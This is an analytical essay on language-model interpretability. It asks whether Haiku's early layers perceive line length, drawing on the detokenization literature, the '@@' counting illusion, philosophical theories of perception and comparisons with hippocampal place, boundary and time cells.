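The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives a prior probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis H that Haiku and the hippocampus use the same code for position. The numbers here are only illustrative.

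Suppose the evidence is that the model has features with limited, overlapping fields. Such fields are very likely if the code is the same, say 0.9. They are also fairly likely if it isn't, say 0.6, since many systems that represent a smooth quantity could have them, and place-like units appear even in some untrained networks. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability from 0.2 to about 0.27.

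Suppose instead that somebody works out from brain recordings how fast the fields should widen, writes the number down, and then finds it in the model. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of this result might be only 0.5, because the calculation could be wrong in its details. But if the codes are different, there is little reason to expect that particular number, so the probability might be 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises the odds to 2.5 and the probability of the hypothesis to about 0.71.

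The overlapping fields were more likely than the number if the hypothesis is true, but the number is still far better evidence, because a match is strongest as evidence when it would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. Specific predictions are therefore more useful, preferably ones that differ between rival hypotheses.

Weak evidence can add up if the pieces are independent. Ten resemblances with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to about 58 and raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.94. But if all ten follow from a single fact, they provide little more evidence than one. So one can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios of the place-cell and number comparisons, because both use the same ten features.

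### Matches get reported and mismatches don't

Predicting a resemblance in advance matters because it prevents researchers from choosing the comparison after seeing the result. Neuroscientists have described many cell types and effects, and a researcher with an interesting set of features can look through them for something similar. The ten position features, for example, might equally remind someone of time cells, which fire one after another as an interval passes.

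To see what this freedom costs, take the stronger evidence from the example, with its probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and suppose that researchers can make twenty independent comparisons of that quality. If the hypothesis is false, the probability that at least one of them matches by luck is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the hypothesis is true, at least one match is practically certain. Learning only that there was a match therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.28 instead of 0.71. Reporting all twenty results could even reverse the conclusion. A true hypothesis should produce about ten matches, so one match and nineteen failures would count heavily against it.

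Real comparisons are rarely independent, and usually nobody knows how many a researcher considered. Even honest researchers notice similarities and write about them, but seldom see the lack of one as a finding. Bartha remarks that analogies are always presented in a partisan way, since advocates stress the similarities and critics stress the differences. He also rejects the economist Roy Harrod's attempt to treat the known properties of two things as a random sample of all their properties, because nobody draws those properties at random.

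Guest and Martin describe a similar imbalance in research that compares neural networks with brains. Researchers often conclude that a network works like a brain when its activity correlates with brain data. But if the same network mistakes a slightly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, which no person would do, they tend to conclude that it needs different training or a better design. No result can count against the claim that networks are like brains if successes support it and failures only lead to another version of the network. In a fair comparison, researchers would decide in advance which properties should match and report the results for all of them.

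### Common descent and convergence

Biologists distinguish two main reasons why organisms resemble each other. The first is common descent. For example, the visual systems of humans and other primates are highly homologous, with the same identifiable areas (Cao and Yamins, 2021, *Explanatory models in neuroscience*). Humans and monkeys inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, so a neuroscientist who finds a mechanism in a monkey has reason to expect it in humans.

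The other reason is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to similar problems. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina, but these eyes evolved largely independently. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, whereas in octopuses they run behind it and leave none. The similarity is good evidence that both eyes evolved to solve the same optical problem, but weak evidence about how they are wired.

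Language models share no ancestor with rats or people, so a real resemblance between their features and brain cells would have to come from convergence. The models do inherit some things from humans, though. The artificial neuron began as a simplified description of the biological one, and the models learn from text that people wrote. That text reflects human habits, such as how often people mention small and large numbers, and those habits could influence how a model represents numbers. But the text contains no recordings of neurons, so a model can't have copied tuning curves from it.

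Guest and Martin put arguments from monkeys to humans and arguments from networks to humans into the same logical form. In Norton's terms, though, the two arguments rest on quite different facts. Common descent gives a reason to expect the same mechanism in a monkey and a human. Networks and humans don't share that descent, so convergence between them is more direct evidence of a shared pressure than of a shared mechanism. Even a shared pressure needs independent evidence, because chance or the research method could also explain the likeness.

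### The same performance from different mechanisms

Quite different mechanisms can do the same thing, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that both tell the time and look identical from the outside, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Studying the inside of one clock won't tell you what is inside the other.

They think much work comparing networks and brains ignores this and commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a model works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain data, but it doesn't follow that a model whose activity correlates with brain data works as the brain does. They also present the mistake as a bad analogy: digital clocks display the time, clockwork clocks display the time and need winding, and therefore digital clocks need winding. By Bartha's criteria, the analogy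 fails because of the target. Winding drives the display in a clockwork clock, but a digital clock has another source of power, so its display doesn't depend on winding.

This is plainly right as a point about deduction. But scientists routinely infer the best explanation of their data, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that such inferences have the same logical form as the fallacy. The question is then how probable the match would be if the mechanisms were different. Multiple realizability is a reason to think it could be quite probable, and so to keep the likelihood ratio for "same mechanism" close to 1. Guest and Martin add that appealing to probability doesn't help if the assumed relation between models and brains is wrong. The objection is weaker against the hypothesis of a shared code, because a code is internal to a system and researchers have compared tuning curves, not just performance.

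Cao and Yamins reply by asking at what level of detail the mechanisms need to match. They start from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver's criterion that a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to components of the real mechanism and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the components. Cao and Yamins add that the model must be complete enough to run and reproduce the phenomenon, and that researchers should map it onto a brain the way they map one animal's brain onto another's. No two animals have the same neurons, so neuroscientists already ignore many details when they compare brains.

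A mechanical clock counts the swings of a pendulum or balance wheel, and a digital clock usually counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal, so at that level of abstraction they share a mechanism. But nobody could have discovered this by looking only at their displays. Likewise, to show that Haiku and the brain share a mechanism for the character count, someone would have to identify the parts of the brain that correspond to Haiku's counting heads and boundary heads, and a similarity between tuning curves doesn't identify any.

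Cao and Yamins also argue that a task can limit how many mechanisms could perform it. They picture each setting of a network's parameters as a point in a landscape, where height is performance on the task. If the landscape has a single peak, any system that does the task well must be near it, so two successful systems will be alike. If it has many scattered peaks, the solution a system reaches depends mostly on accidents of its history. The height and number of the peaks depend on the task and the type of network.

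The main evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained convolutional networks, a type of image model, to sort photographs into a thousand categories, without using any brain data. A linear transformation of the later layers' activity still predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. It predicted them better than idealized models that were simply given each object's correct category. Shared information about categories therefore can't fully explain the match, which suggests that having to compute the categories from pixels shaped both systems in similar ways. Critics have objected that these networks rely on texture in ways that people don't, but predicting neural responses is still much stronger evidence than finding that two sets of curves look alike.

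The argument may not extend far to line breaking. Cao and Yamins require that the two systems share a difficult task and that the model's architecture be plausible for the brain. Rats' place cells and a language model's character count share at most the much more general task of representing a position precisely enough to act on it. A transformer's attention heads can also access any earlier token directly, which seems implausible for a brain. The fine-tuning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B also suggests that more than one solution works well, since a straight-line code for the count helped almost as much as a helix. The researchers imposed both formats, though, so the experiment doesn't show which one ordinary training would favour.

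## Whether early layers perceive text

Gurnee and colleagues describe the early layers as perceiving text without setting out an argument for the word, but one can put an argument together from different parts of their paper:

1. The early layers work out properties of the text that the input format leaves out, such as length and position.
2. They do so before the model processes meaning.
3. Context can mislead their estimates.
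4. The early stages of vision do the same.

The argument would conclude that the early layers perceive text. It is an argument from analogy, so by Bartha's standards it needs some reason to think that the first three steps describe what makes early vision a kind of perception, not just what early vision happens to do. The steps themselves also need checking.

The first holds for the position in the line, which the early layers have to compute. Token length is less clear, because a token's lookup vector already encodes it. Training fixed that vector, so it is the same in every text. Using a token's length is therefore closer to remembering a word's spelling than to measuring the word on a page.

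Haiku also represents properties of layout other than line position. In a set of twenty synthetic tables, Gurnee and colleagues found features for a cell's row and column. They also found features for how much room was left in a line when it ended. This helps to predict the next word, because if a line ends with six characters to spare, the next word must have been too long to fit. They didn't trace how the model computes any of these features. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) offers some support from other models, citing a study in which the early layers of text models encoded superficial properties such as the number of letters, which faded in deeper layers.

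### Detokenization and the stages of processing

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". They proposed that a model's first layers help map such pieces to a representation of the whole word's meaning, a process they called de-tokenization (recounted in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025).

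In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) hypothesized that language models in general process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. Wes Gurnee is also the first author of the line-breaking study, so the two labels don't come from opposing groups of researchers. The researchers deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring layers, and measured how much the predictions changed. The models usually kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy. When the researchers deleted or moved the first layer, however, the models became extremely unsure of the next token.

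| Stage | What the layers do | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers is disastrous |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on the context | Probes get more accurate, but the predicted next token hardly improves |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidates for the next token | Neurons appear that make particular tokens more likely |
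| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, since several can happen at once. The deletion experiment shows that the rest of the model depends on the first layer, but not what that layer does. The finding that early layers attend disproportionately to the previous five tokens is more specific, because one would expect it if these layers joined tokens back into words.

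The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested how much the early layers depend on nearby text. They took tokens from long passages, cut everything except the last few tokens before each one, and compared the residual stream with and without the earlier text. With five tokens left, the two versions were much more alike in the early layers than in the later ones, though not identical, which the team calls a "soft specialisation". With ten tokens left, the residual stream hardly changed for fragments of words, but it changed substantially for punctuation, which included line breaks, even after the first layer. One possible reason is that a line-break token already holds information about the whole line it ends, as it does in Haiku. The team suggests others, such as that early punctuation marks may have a special role as resting positions for attention heads.

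Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account of the mechanism in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, split each in two, and compared the model's representation of the split word near the end of processing with that of the intact word. The split "po" + "or" ended up close to "poor", with a cosine similarity of 0.91, but "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 with "error". The researchers then copied activations from successful splits into failed ones. In pairs that share the second piece, such as these, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the model's second layer) moved the failed word 53 per cent of the way towards representing the successful one. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the output of the MLP in the same layer also moved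 the failed word 53 per cent of the way. So attention brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. In the twelve models they studied, this process took up the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers.

This is good causal evidence that early layers assemble words. It also casts doubt on the claim that their work comes before meaning, because an assembled word is already a representation with a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure when Haiku begins to represent what words mean. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, measured this in Llama-3.2-3b, which has 28 layers. He gave it short texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers on each layer to predict, for instance, whether the object is edible. These classifiers did best at layers 2 to 7. Classifiers for relations between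 two objects did best at layers 8 to 12, and those for analogies among four objects at layers 10 to 15.

In the related Llama-3.1-8B, Sinii and Balagansky could read the character count best at layer 5. The models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but the count and the meanings of single words seem to be clearest at about the same depth. A more defensible second step would be that the early layers compute the count before the model relates words to one another. Even that may not hold for every model. Gemma-3-4B's count was clearest later, at layer 18, and in an 80-layer Llama model Bogdan found that relations between words peaked twice, with a dip in between, which doesn't fit a steady progression from simple to abstract.

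*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper also led by Gurnee, comes closer to the perceptual label. It calls the early layers sensory, the middle ones a workspace and the last ones motor. The researchers replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' lookup vectors, and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations shifted gradually with the blend. From about a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

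The gradual shift in early layers and the sharp switch in later ones look like a sensory stage that registers the input, followed by a stage that settles on an interpretation. The sharp switch is informative, but the gradual shift is less so, because the residual stream starts out as the blend and each layer only adds to it. Early activations would therefore tend to follow the blend's proportions whether or not those layers did anything sensory.

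### What "perception" predicts that "detokenization" does not

Under either label, we would expect early layers to combine neighbouring tokens, and damage to those layers to disrupt all later processing. But "detokenization" is too narrow a name for what happens in Haiku's first two layers. Detokenization ends once the pieces of a word have been combined, and a model that did nothing else would have no reason to track how full the line is. A line of 150 characters contains more than thirty tokens, far more than any ordinary word.

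The findings on early layers fit "computing surface properties of the text" just as well as "perception", and the plainer description doesn't classify the process as psychological. To be worth using, "perception" should predict something that the plainer description doesn't. If the early layers perceive text, their estimates should stay the same when the same line is split into different tokens. Separating cues that usually occur together should cause systematic errors, which might persist even when the prompt contains the information needed to correct them. There might also be aftereffects, as there are for many properties in human vision. For example, the layers might estimate a line as shorter after a run of very long ones.

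Mistakes alone wouldn't favour either label. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicted much the same continuations as after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted endings such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". This is a misreading of the text, but it is also simply a failure of detokenization.

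### The "@@" illusion

Gurnee and colleagues looked for systematic errors by creating what they describe as a "visual illusion" for a language model. They first checked what the heads involved in character counting do in a wider range of texts. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In git diffs, a format for recording changes to files, they attend instead from the line break to the delimiter "@@". This may well be useful in a diff, where the model might need to start counting from somewhere other than the last line break.

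The researchers then inserted "@@" into the sentence about aluminum, which has nothing to do with code, without changing the line length. As they had predicted, the heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the earlier line break. The insertion also disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original sentence.

To find out whether any odd pair of characters would do this, they tried 180 different pairs in the same two places, half of them made of one character repeated. Most pairs had a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, which usually remained the most likely next token. Repeating a character made no clear difference. A few pairs, including "@@" and ">>", disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these were related to code or served as delimiters. The pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to have a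 larger effect on the prediction.

In a further test, the model had to explicitly compare the lengths of two pieces of text. "@@" affected these judgments too, regardless of the order of the choices. When the text after "@@" was by itself longer than the alternative, the model picked the alternative as shorter, as one would expect if it measured from "@@" instead of from the beginning.

The first result has another possible explanation. Code often has no fixed line width, so "@@" might make a line break less likely just by making the passage look like code. That wouldn't explain a wrong answer to a question about length, which is why the explicit test matters. The correlation with attention doesn't rule out this explanation, because characters typical of code could both attract the heads and change what kind of text the model predicts. Two experiments would be more decisive, but Gurnee and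 colleagues report neither. One would leave "@@" in place and force the heads to attend to the line break again. The other would use the probes to see whether the count itself had changed.

Gurnee and colleagues say they are "not claiming any direct analogy" with illusions in human vision, though they find the parallels suggestive. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. According to one family of explanations, the visual system applies expectations about depth that are usually reliable but wrong for a flat drawing. Gurnee and colleagues interpret their own result similarly, suggesting that the model misapplies something it learned from diffs.

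That seems plausible, but it is weak evidence for calling the process perception. Any learned method of counting that uses delimiters to decide where to start will sometimes start at the wrong one. The experiment is better evidence for the researchers' account of how the heads work, since they used that account to work out which characters would disrupt the counting.

### Four accounts of perception

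Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what perception is, and four of the best-known accounts lead to rather different conclusions about whether early layers perceive text.

In the 1860s, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in his *Treatise on Physiological Optics* that perception works like an unconscious inference. The light that reaches the eye is compatible with many scenes, and we see the one that past experience makes most likely. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this very well, because the tokens determine the count completely, even though the early layers only approximate it.

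The line width is a better example, because it doesn't appear in the text. Suppose one line has 46 characters and the next word would have needed 7 more, including the space. The limit must then be between 46 and 52. If another line has 49 characters and the next word would have needed 5 more, the limit is between 49 and 53, so the two lines together narrow it to between 49 and 52. Haiku places its line breaks correctly by the third line, so it does estimate a hidden quantity from indirect evidence, and it meets Helmholtz's criterion in that loose sense. A stricter version would also require it to combine the evidence well. Averaging the two line lengths, for example, would fail here, because 47.5 is too short for the second line. No one has tested whether Haiku meets the stricter version.

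In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from the mere registration of a signal. His main criterion is constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same while the signals it produces vary. A sheet of paper looks white in both sunlight and shade, although the eye receives very different amounts of light. Haiku has something like this constancy. Lines with the same number of characters lead to nearly the same place on the curve even when their tokens are quite different, and the boundary heads respond to an approaching limit in lines of any width.

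Busigin and Pinter's experiments provide a cleaner test of constancy, since they present the same word in different tokens. In the fifth of cases where Llama-2-7B reconstructed the split word best, its top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the worst fifth. The model thus has constancy for some words but not others. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on the character count by splitting the tokens of a line more finely. The count might well rise, because Haiku's heads start from the number of tokens and correct only roughly for their length.

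Burge also thinks that perception represents things in the environment, not just patterns in the perceiver's input. The number of characters in a line is a fact about the input. The width limit is more plausibly a fact about the environment, because it comes from whatever program or typist broke the lines. But probes can't show whether Haiku represents the limit as a fact about a document or only as a regularity in its tokens. So the model partly meets the criterion of constancy, but it is doubtful whether it meets the criterion of objectivity.

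Ned Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that perception differs from thought in its format. Perceptual representations are iconic, which means roughly that they represent as pictures do, with variations in the representation mirroring variations in what it represents. They are also nonconceptual, since they don't consist of the concepts we use in thinking. The feature manifold for the character count is iconic to some extent, because nearby counts have similar vectors. It is less so at longer range, where the ringing can make the vectors for two distant counts more alike than those for two counts a moderate distance apart.

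The bigger problem is that this format is widespread in language models. Gurnee and colleagues point out that other researchers have found similar curves for colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century, and nobody would conclude from such a curve that a model perceives the year 1950. The shape of the representation is therefore no evidence that the early layers perceive anything. This is no objection to Block's theory, because he doesn't claim that everything iconic is perceptual.

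The evidence on whether Haiku's count is conceptual is indirect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding directions in a model's activations that dispose it to say a particular word, now or later. The lens finds little of interest in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, it finds concepts that the model can report and reason with. Low-level syntax and bookkeeping, such as the length of a line in characters, mostly fall outside this set, as expected if the count is nonconceptual. However, the lens may miss content that is present in the early layers, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Haiku's count partly meets the requirement of an iconic format, but whether it is nonconceptual is untested.

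In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor proposed that perceptual systems are encapsulated, meaning that they have no access to most of what a person believes. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after one has measured them and found them equal. Fodor counted the systems that take in language as perceptual, so he wouldn't have excluded Haiku's early layers just because they process text. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed many experiments that seemed to show beliefs or desires changing what people see, and argued that the effects were often on judgment, memory or attention instead.

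In a transformer, the first layers can't receive anything from later layers, except when the model writes a token and then reads it as new input. Early processing is therefore strictly shielded from later conclusions. But every layer, including those that have nothing to do with perception, is shielded from the layers above it in the same way, so this can't be a reason to call the early ones perceptual. Fodor meant a boundary between input systems and the rest of the mind. The researchers behind the Jacobian lens found "no obviously separable input processors" in their models and no evidence of encapsulated modules.

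The criterion is more interesting when applied to information in the prompt. The early layers can attend to instructions as well as to the passage, so a sentence explaining that "@@" doesn't start a new line might reach the counting heads and remove the illusion. If the illusion persisted, it would be more like the Müller-Lyer illusion. Haiku thus meets the criterion in a trivial sense but has not been tested in the sense that matters. Firestone and Scholl's distinction would apply to any such test, because a changed answer could come from a changed count or from a later stage that uses the count differently.

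### A script, a braille reader and a model that sees images

A one-line script can count the characters in a line of text, a property that isn't explicit in the input and has nothing to do with meaning. The script can also make mistakes. Some files store "é" as a letter followed by a separate accent, and many scripts will then count two characters where a reader sees one. If a programmer made the script restart its count at every "@@", it would go wrong in much the same way as Haiku. The script would then satisfy the first three steps of the argument, yet hardly anyone would say that it perceives text. So those steps don't establish perception, even if all of them are true. One could add that perception has to be learned, or that it must involve inference about something hidden, but the argument would then depend mainly on those additions.

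Another objection is that language models receive symbols, whereas perception has to start from something more basic. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that human perception actively organises what we sense into objects, agents and intentions, whereas tokenization, the equivalent stage in a language model, only divides text formally and mechanically into units from a predetermined vocabulary.

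The usual reply is that the brain also receives a code, since every sense organ sends it electrical signals rather than light or sound. The contrast also seems to compare the wrong stages. A tokenizer is more like an eye than like the whole of human perception, so anything like organising the input would have to happen in the layers after it.

Braille readers plainly perceive the cells they touch, so discrete symbols are no obstacle to perception. A braille cell is a pattern of up to six raised dots, and in contracted English braille a single cell can stand for a whole word such as "the" or "and", much as a token does. But to work out how many letters a line of braille would take up in print, readers would have to remember that the cell for "the" stands for three letters and add them to the rest. They would be calculating from what they know, even if practice made it effortless, and this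 resembles what Haiku does with the lengths of its tokens.

The reply also overlooks a difference between tokens and nerve signals. A sense organ's signals usually vary in a regular way with what it senses. Brighter light changes how fast cells in the retina fire, for instance, and neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. The integer for a token has no such relation to the token's length. The lookup vectors do arrange lengths in an orderly way, but this order comes from training, not from the text the model is reading. So the objection fails as a general claim that perception can't begin with symbols, but it does identify one way that counting characters from tokens differs from sensing.

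Some models that take in images as well as text have an image encoder, which is much easier to call perceptual. It divides the picture into patches and processes them before they enter the language model. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to such models. They could read objects and colours from patches inside the encoder, before the model had combined the image with the question about it. In the language model, the question influenced which concepts were most accessible.

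The image encoder receives the image but not the question, so there is a real boundary between an input system and the rest of the model, of the kind Fodor described. A text-only model seems to lack this boundary, and typed text doesn't pass through the encoder. If a user sends a page as a screenshot, the end of a line is a place in the image, but if the user pastes in the same page as text, the model has to calculate where the line ends. Using "perception" for both would obscure this difference. It would be worth checking whether both routes lead to the same representation of position in the line, as sight and touch can both tell us an object's shape. If they do, the case for using the word for both would be stronger.

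### Why nothing follows about experience

Even if the early layers met all four criteria, this wouldn't show that a language model experiences anything, because the criteria concern how a system processes its input and what format it uses. Human perception doesn't always come with reported experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often point to objects there or guess their features better than chance.

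The experiments on Haiku measured what probes can decode, where heads attend and which token the model predicts next. All of these could be the same in a system that has no experiences. Calling the effect of "@@" an illusion makes this easy to forget, because one line of the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer to people, whereas the experiments showed only a mistaken estimate in Haiku.

Researchers who apply words like "perceive" and "conscious" to language models mostly say that they don't mean the models have experiences. Huang and Wang explain that they use "conscious" for certain functions and don't claim that their models have subjective experience. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) use "perceive" in another sense in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*. They found that telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear" makes its representations more similar to those of image or audio models,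 and they note that text-only models "ostensibly lack any direct perceptual experience".

The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens take no position on subjective experience either. They study conscious access in a functional sense, meaning that information is available for report and reasoning. The early layers would be an unlikely place to find even this, because the contents that the lens identifies as available in this way emerge only about a third of the way through the model.

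## Position features compared with place cells and boundary cells

Neuroscientists have recorded enough place and boundary cells to check the comparison with position features in some detail, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether early layers perceive anything. Place and boundary cells also do several things that a row of overlapping response curves doesn't describe.

### Place cells in boxes and on tracks

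John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971. They recorded 76 units in the hippocampus of rats on a platform, and eight fired only or mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform and faced a particular way. Later recordings showed that the effect of direction depends on the surroundings. In an open box, most place cells fire in the same spot whichever way the animal faces. On a narrow track, many fire only on runs in one direction, or in different spots on the outward and return runs.

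The area in which a place cell fires is its place field. A cell usually has one field in a small box, and on a short track the cells' single fields form a neat row. The pattern is less regular in larger spaces. In 2021 Tamir Eliav and colleagues published recordings from bats flying through a 200-metre tunnel. The fields were between 0.6 and 32 metres long, individual cells had several of them, and two fields of the same cell could differ as much as twentyfold in size.

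Place cells also change their fields when the animal moves to a different room. Some stop firing, others start, and others fire in a new spot with no obvious relation to the old one. Neuroscientists call this global remapping. In rate remapping, which can happen when only the colour of the walls changes, the fields stay in place but the cells' firing rates within them change.

A 1996 experiment is especially relevant to counting characters. Katalin Gothard, William Skaggs and Bruce McNaughton trained rats to run along a track between a box and a fixed reward site, and moved the box between runs. On the first part of the outward run, the place fields moved with the box, so each cell fired at a fixed distance from the rat's starting point. Further along the track, the fields kept a fixed position relative to the reward site instead.

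### Border cells and boundary vector cells

Also in 1996, O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded the same place cells in a small square box, a large one and two rectangular ones. Stretching the box often stretched a cell's field or split it in two, and the peaks tended to keep a fixed distance from the nearest walls. To explain this, Burgess, Tom Hartley and their co-workers proposed in 2000 that place cells receive input from cells that are each tuned to a boundary at a distance d in a direction φ. A piece of wall at distance r in direction θ would drive such a cell in proportion to

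exp(−(r − d)² / 2σ_d²) · exp(−(θ − φ)² / 2σ_φ²),

where σ_d and σ_φ are the widths of the tuning for distance and direction, and σ_d increases with d. A place cell would add up several of these inputs and fire where the sum passes a threshold.

The cells in this model were hypothetical when researchers developed it. In 2009 Colin Lever and colleagues reported cells of this kind in the subiculum, an area next to the hippocampus proper. When they put a barrier into the box, a cell that fired near a wall could gain a second firing field at the same distance and direction from the barrier. This is strong evidence for the model, because the model predicted an unusual pattern of firing before anyone had recorded it.

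Border cells are in a different region, the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the input to the hippocampus. Trygve Solstad and colleagues found in 2008 that these cells keep firing along the edge when the enclosure is stretched. Border cells make up less than a tenth of the cells in the area. One can think of a border cell as a boundary vector cell with a very short preferred distance, although it isn't settled whether the two are a single class.

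### Comparing the properties one by one

| Property | Place and boundary cells | Features in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling | Place fields together cover the space | Ten features cover the counts from 1 to 150 |
| Overlap | Many cells fire at any one location | Two features are active at most counts |
| Width of the fields | Narrower near walls, wider in the interior | Wider towards the end of the line |
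| Distance from an edge | Boundary vector cells have a preferred distance and direction | Boundary features respond to the room left in the line |
| Causal role | Stimulating place cells can change behaviour | Changing the count can change the line break |
| Reference frame | Usually the room; on tracks, partly the starting point | The last line break |
| Remapping | Unrelated fields in a different room | Largely the same features at different line widths; other changes of format untested |
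| Timing | Spikes shift against a brain rhythm as the animal crosses a field | One fixed value for each token |

Haiku's position features match place cells in their tiling and overlap, which are the basis of the original comparison, but their widths match less well. In 2022 Sander Tanni, William de Cothi and Caswell Barry reported that place fields near the walls of large enclosures were small and numerous, while those in the interior were larger and further apart. If the same held on a track with a wall at each end, the fields would be widest in the middle, whereas Haiku's fields get wider all the way along the line.

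A possible reason is that only the start of the line is fixed. Line widths differ between documents, but distance from the start means the same thing in all of them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor, which would explain why dictionaries of different sizes divide up the count in nearly the same way.

The count features look a lot like boundary vector cells tuned to the wall behind the animal. Their tuning widens with distance from the last line break, just as the cells' tuning widens with distance from the wall in Hartley and Burgess's model. On a track of fixed length, such a cell and a place cell would fire in the same spots. Researchers can tell them apart only by moving the wall, as Gothard and her co-workers did with the box. The count features always follow the last line break, so they behave like the fields on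 the first part of the rats' run.

Gurnee and colleagues compare boundary cells with the features that track the approaching end of the line. Different features respond most strongly at different distances from the edge, as do different boundary cells. A boundary vector cell is also tuned to direction, but a line can run out in only one direction, so the comparison covers only the distance half of the definition. A rat can see or touch the wall, whereas Haiku has to infer the limit from earlier lines.

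The order of computation also differs. In Hartley and Burgess's model, place cells get their fields from boundary vector cells. In Haiku, the boundary signal depends on the position signal, because the boundary heads compute the remaining room from the count and the line width. The biological model may be wrong about this, but if it is right, the two systems have similar tuning curves despite computing position and boundaries in opposite orders. That would be evidence against a shared mechanism, and the tuning curves alone could not provide it.

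Tables would test the comparison with place cells better than lines do, because tables have two dimensions. A place cell in a room responds to a combination of coordinates, such as a spot near the north wall and halfway along it. Gurnee and colleagues report row features and column features but don't mention features for single table cells. Separate row and column features would encode position differently from place cells. But the researchers show the row features only on separators in the first column, so those features may depend on the column too.

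Experiments on mice and on Haiku support the hypothesis that both the brain and the model represent and use a position along a line. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues stimulated small groups of place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. When they stimulated cells with fields at the reward site, the mice licked for a reward in other parts of the corridor. The experiment that patched the count in Haiku was similar, but it replaced the activity in a whole subspace, whereas Robinson and colleagues chose individual cells by their place fields. The experiments don't show whether the two codes are alike.

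Remapping is harder to judge. Changing the line width doesn't cause anything like global remapping, because features keep their preferred counts. Some features do respond more strongly in wide lines or close to the limit, which is reminiscent of rate remapping. But changing the line width is a small change, more like moving a wall than changing rooms. Source code or a table might be the equivalent of a different room, and whether features remap there is still an open question.

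The clearest mismatch is in timing. As a rat runs, electrical activity in its hippocampus oscillates about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. O'Keefe and Michael Recce reported in 1993 that a place cell fires earlier and earlier in the cycle as the rat crosses its field, so the timing of the spikes carries information about position that the firing rate doesn't. Place cells can also fire in sequence while an animal rests, as if it were running along the track again. Haiku's early layers have no rhythm and no activity that continues by itself. They compute a value for each token from the tokens before it, and can do this for every token in a prompt at once. These differences are much more likely if the mechanisms differ than if they are the same. They provide little evidence for or against a shared code if the code is defined by average responses alone.

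### Time cells and distance on a treadmill

The count in a line starts at a particular event, only goes up, and returns to zero at the next line break. Position on a track differs because an animal can stop or turn around. Another kind of cell in the hippocampus seems to fit better. In 2011 Christopher MacDonald and colleagues recorded from rats that had to wait about ten seconds between seeing an object and smelling an odour. Different cells, which they called time cells, fired at different moments and together covered the delay. Eva Pastalkova and colleagues had found similar sequences in 2008 in rats running in a wheel.

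Time cells that peak later have wider fields. Rui Cao and colleagues reported in 2022 that this widening follows a logarithmic scale, so a cell that peaks twice as late has a field about twice as wide. Haiku's fields widen too, so time cells match the count in three ways that place cells don't: a definite starting event, a single direction and a steady increase in width.

But nothing in Haiku corresponds to a duration. The nearest equivalent is the number of tokens, and the features seem to track characters instead. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem in separating time from distance. When an animal runs on a treadmill at constant speed, the two increase together, so one can't tell which of them a cell tracks. In 2013 Benjamin Kraus and colleagues varied the speed and found that some cells tracked time, others tracked distance, and many tracked both.

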